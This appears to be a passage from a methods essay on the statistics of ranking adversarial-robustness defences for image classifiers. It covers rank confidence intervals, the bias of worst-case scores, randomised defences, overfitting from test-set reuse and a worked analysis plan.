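Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing each pair of defences with a test that uses only those two defences' results, then correcting for the number of pairs. One suitable test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, ranks the gaps between two defences by size and checks whether the larger gaps tend to favour one of them. However, it still treats related attacks as independent.

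### Confidence intervals for ranks

A list of 78 test results doesn't clearly show how certain each leaderboard position is. *A Simple Joint Confidence Region for A Ranking of K Populations* (Klein, Wright and Wieczorek, 2018) gives a method for official statistics that finds each entry's range of possible ranks by counting intervals. It starts with a confidence interval for each entry, widened by Bonferroni's method so that all the intervals are likely to be right at once. An entry's best possible rank is one more than the number of intervals that lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is that best rank plus the number of intervals that overlap its own.

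One example ranks the American states and Washington, D.C., by average travel time to work. Illinois has an estimate of 28.17 minutes and an interval from 27.83 to 28.51. Four intervals lie entirely above this one and two overlap it, so Illinois ranks somewhere from fifth to seventh.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, use paired tests instead, which suits defences that face the same images. For each defence, the tester takes these steps:

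1. Test whether each rival is better, using Holm's method at 2.5%, and count the rivals that pass.
2. Test whether each rival is worse, in the same way, and count those too.
3. Set the best possible rank to one more than the first count.
4. Set the worst possible rank to the number of defences minus the second count.

The table shows both methods applied to five invented defences tested on the same 1,000 images. The gap between any two defences has a standard error of 1.0 point.

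| Defence | Robust accuracy (%) | Usual rank | Rank interval from separate accuracies | Rank interval from paired tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 71.0 | 1 | 1–4 | 1–3 |
| F2 | 69.5 | 2 | 1–4 | 1–3 |
| F3 | 68.8 | 3 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| F4 | 67.0 | 4 | 1–5 | 3–4 |
| F5 | 60.0 | 5 | 4–5 | 5 |

F4 trails F1, F2 and F3 by 4.0, 2.5 and 1.8 standard errors. The corresponding thresholds under Holm's method are 2.50, 2.39 and 2.24, so F1 and F2 are significantly better than F4, but F3 is not. F4 is therefore third at best.

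The paired intervals are narrower partly because their guarantee is weaker. Each one contains its defence's true rank with 95% probability, whereas Klein and colleagues' intervals all contain their true ranks simultaneously with that probability. *Comparing Methods for Constructing Confidence Regions for Rankings* (2026) gives both kinds of interval the same joint guarantee and still finds that those based on differences are narrower, though the advantage is smaller with 51 entries.

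Resampling the images many times and recording how each defence's rank varies is a shortcut that is likely to fail on robustness leaderboards, because near ties are common there. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, intervals made this way contained the true rank only 66% of the time when some models were equally good, compared with 98% for intervals from corrected tests.

A leaderboard could print "1–3" instead of "1" in its rank column. Klein and colleagues also draw a chart with a row for each rank, showing which entries could occupy it. For the five defences above, the first row would list F1, F2 and F3, so a reader would see that the data do not identify a winner.

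Neuhof and Benjamini also predict a model's rank on an untested task. They calculate its rank interval on each existing task, sort the lower and upper ends separately, and use a low value from the first list and a high value from the second as the ends of the predicted range. With only three datasets, such as CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, their method guarantees only a 45% chance that the prediction is right, if each dataset's own intervals have the usual 5% error rate. A 90% guarantee would need at least 39 datasets. The method also assumes that the new task comes from the same source as the old ones. That may be reasonable for a new set of photographs, but not for a new attack, because an attacker will look for one unlike those the defence has survived.

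### The lowest cell and the top defence

A worst-cell score is the lowest of several noisy numbers, so on average it is too low as a prediction for new images. Suppose a defence's true accuracy is 50% under each of 16 attacks, and any two of those attacks give different results on 5% of images. With 1,000 test images, the lowest of the 16 scores will average about 49.1%.

The per-image worst case does not have this bias. Each image either survives all 16 attacks or does not, and the share that survives is, on average, the same for the test images as for new images of the same kind.

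The worst-cell score is biased as a prediction of how the defence will perform on new images. If the defence always gives the same answer to the same image, an altered image that fools it within the budget is a real failure, however many attacks the tester tried before finding it, and it can be counted without correcting for multiple tests.

An attack on a randomised defence can succeed by luck. Suppose the defence labels every image correctly 95% of the time, whether or not someone has altered it. If each of 16 attacks gets one try, at least one will succeed on 56% of images, since 1 − 0.95¹⁶ is 0.56. The per-image worst-case accuracy would then be only 44%, even though no attack had any effect. To separate luck from a real weakness, the tester can save the altered images and rerun the defence on them several times. Lucky successes do matter if the threat model lets an attacker keep trying,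 since the attacker will eventually get one.

The top of a ranking has the opposite bias, because the defence that comes first has usually benefited from chance. If ten defences are equally robust and each pair disagrees on 8% of images, the top score will be too high by an average of about 1.0 percentage points with 1,000 images and 0.3 with 10,000. *The Leaderboard Lottery* studies this for language models, using data modelled on a public leaderboard. The reported winner was truly the best model at most 58% of the time, and on some of the data it never was. The paper recommends publishing a set of plausible winners.

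Choosing a defence's settings by their test results has a similar effect. BackdoorBench's version of ANP sets its threshold for removing neurons using the attack success rate on the test set, which a real defender would not know. When Xu and colleagues used a rule that does not need this rate, ANP lowered a clean network's accuracy by 6.44 points instead of 2.49.

### Many submissions to one test set

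The same kind of selection can happen across a whole research field, as developers test on the same images, keep what works and try again. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how far this could go in a contest that scores every submission but keeps the true labels secret. A contestant submits many lists of random guesses for a two-class problem. About half of them score above 50% by luck. The majority vote of those lists gets a much higher score, because each contains slightly more correct labels than incorrect ones. On new images, the majority vote is no better than guessing. The false gain grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of test images.

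One remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the same contestant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the contestant cannot learn from small random changes in the score. One version sets the margin at about one standard error of the paired difference. The worst-case error then grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions instead of its square root. A contestant with several accounts can weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test images needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

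The Ladder would do little for RobustBench. The CIFAR-10 test images, their labels and AutoAttack are all public, so developers can test as often as they like before submitting. The Ladder would suit a contest with secret images, like the one in 2017.

Early evidence conflicted on how much harm reusing a test set does in practice. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports that Kaggle contests often showed significant overfitting to the reused test set. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in a Kaggle contest with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. They also compared the top entry with the next nine on separate data, and only the eighth and ninth differed significantly from it after Bonferroni correction.

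Later evidence is mostly reassuring. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes a study of about a hundred Kaggle contests that found little overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that models kept nearly the same ranking on new images collected to match ImageNet. One possible reason, given in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), is that a test set with many classes is harder to overfit.

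Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of tuning on the test set by training 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 combinations of training settings and chose the best, once by accuracy on separate validation data and once by accuracy on the test set. On CIFAR-10, choosing by the test set raised the average accuracy of each of eight architectures by 0.08 to 0.18 points and did not change their ranking.

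We can learn little about near ties from that result, because the eight architectures were mostly too far apart to change places. The models in the other four benchmarks were closer together. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned one model at a time on the test set and its rivals on validation data, 17 of the 32 models overtook a rival. When they tuned every model on the test set, only two neighbouring pairs swapped places. Tuning on the test set is therefore most harmful when only some developers do it.

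Their CIFAR-10 figures are for clean accuracy, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment for robust accuracy. If the effect is similar, it could change the order of RobustBench entries with close scores.

Reusing the same attacks is probably a greater risk than reusing the same images. A developer who keeps the version that does best under AutoAttack may end up with one whose weaknesses AutoAttack happens to miss. New test images would not have revealed such weaknesses in the MeanSparse entries described earlier.

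### A worked analysis plan

Suppose a team wants to know whether its new training method beats 12 older ones on CIFAR-10. The team has 16 attacks and can train five networks with each method.

1. Before running any attack, write down the main comparison. Here it is the per-image worst case over the 16 attacks, at 8/255 in ℓ∞, for the new method against each of the 12 others. Also write down the attack settings and how to count runs that crash.
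2. Tune every method with the same effort, on images outside the test set.
3. Run all 16 attacks directly on all 65 networks, using all 10,000 test images, and save every result. This gives 10.4 million yes-or-no answers, or about 1.3 megabytes. If a defence is randomised, test each altered image several times.
4. Estimate the noise by resampling. Draw 10,000 images at random, allowing repeats, and use the same draw for every method. From each method's five networks, draw five in the same way. Recalculate the 12 gaps, and repeat the whole process several thousand times. The standard deviation of each gap over the repeats is its standard error.
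5. Turn the 12 gaps into p-values and apply Holm's method.
6. For a leaderboard, calculate rank intervals from all 78 pairs.
7. Search the rest of the matrix with Benjamini–Hochberg if it is of interest, and check anything surprising on new images before publishing it as a finding.

If the claim is only about specific released networks, the team can skip the extra training and resample only the images. If it is about training methods, five networks is a small sample, so the resampling will understate the training noise by about a tenth, and adding networks would help more than adding repeats.

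Suppose the new method leads its closest rival by 1.0 point, with a standard error of 0.3 points from the choice of images and another 0.3 from training. The combined standard error is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42 points, so the lead is 2.4 standard errors and its p-value is about 0.02. Bonferroni's limit for 12 tests is 0.0042, which would require a lead of 1.2 points. But if the new method has already passed the tests against the other 11 rivals, Holm's limit for the last test is 0.05, and a lead of 1.0 point is enough.
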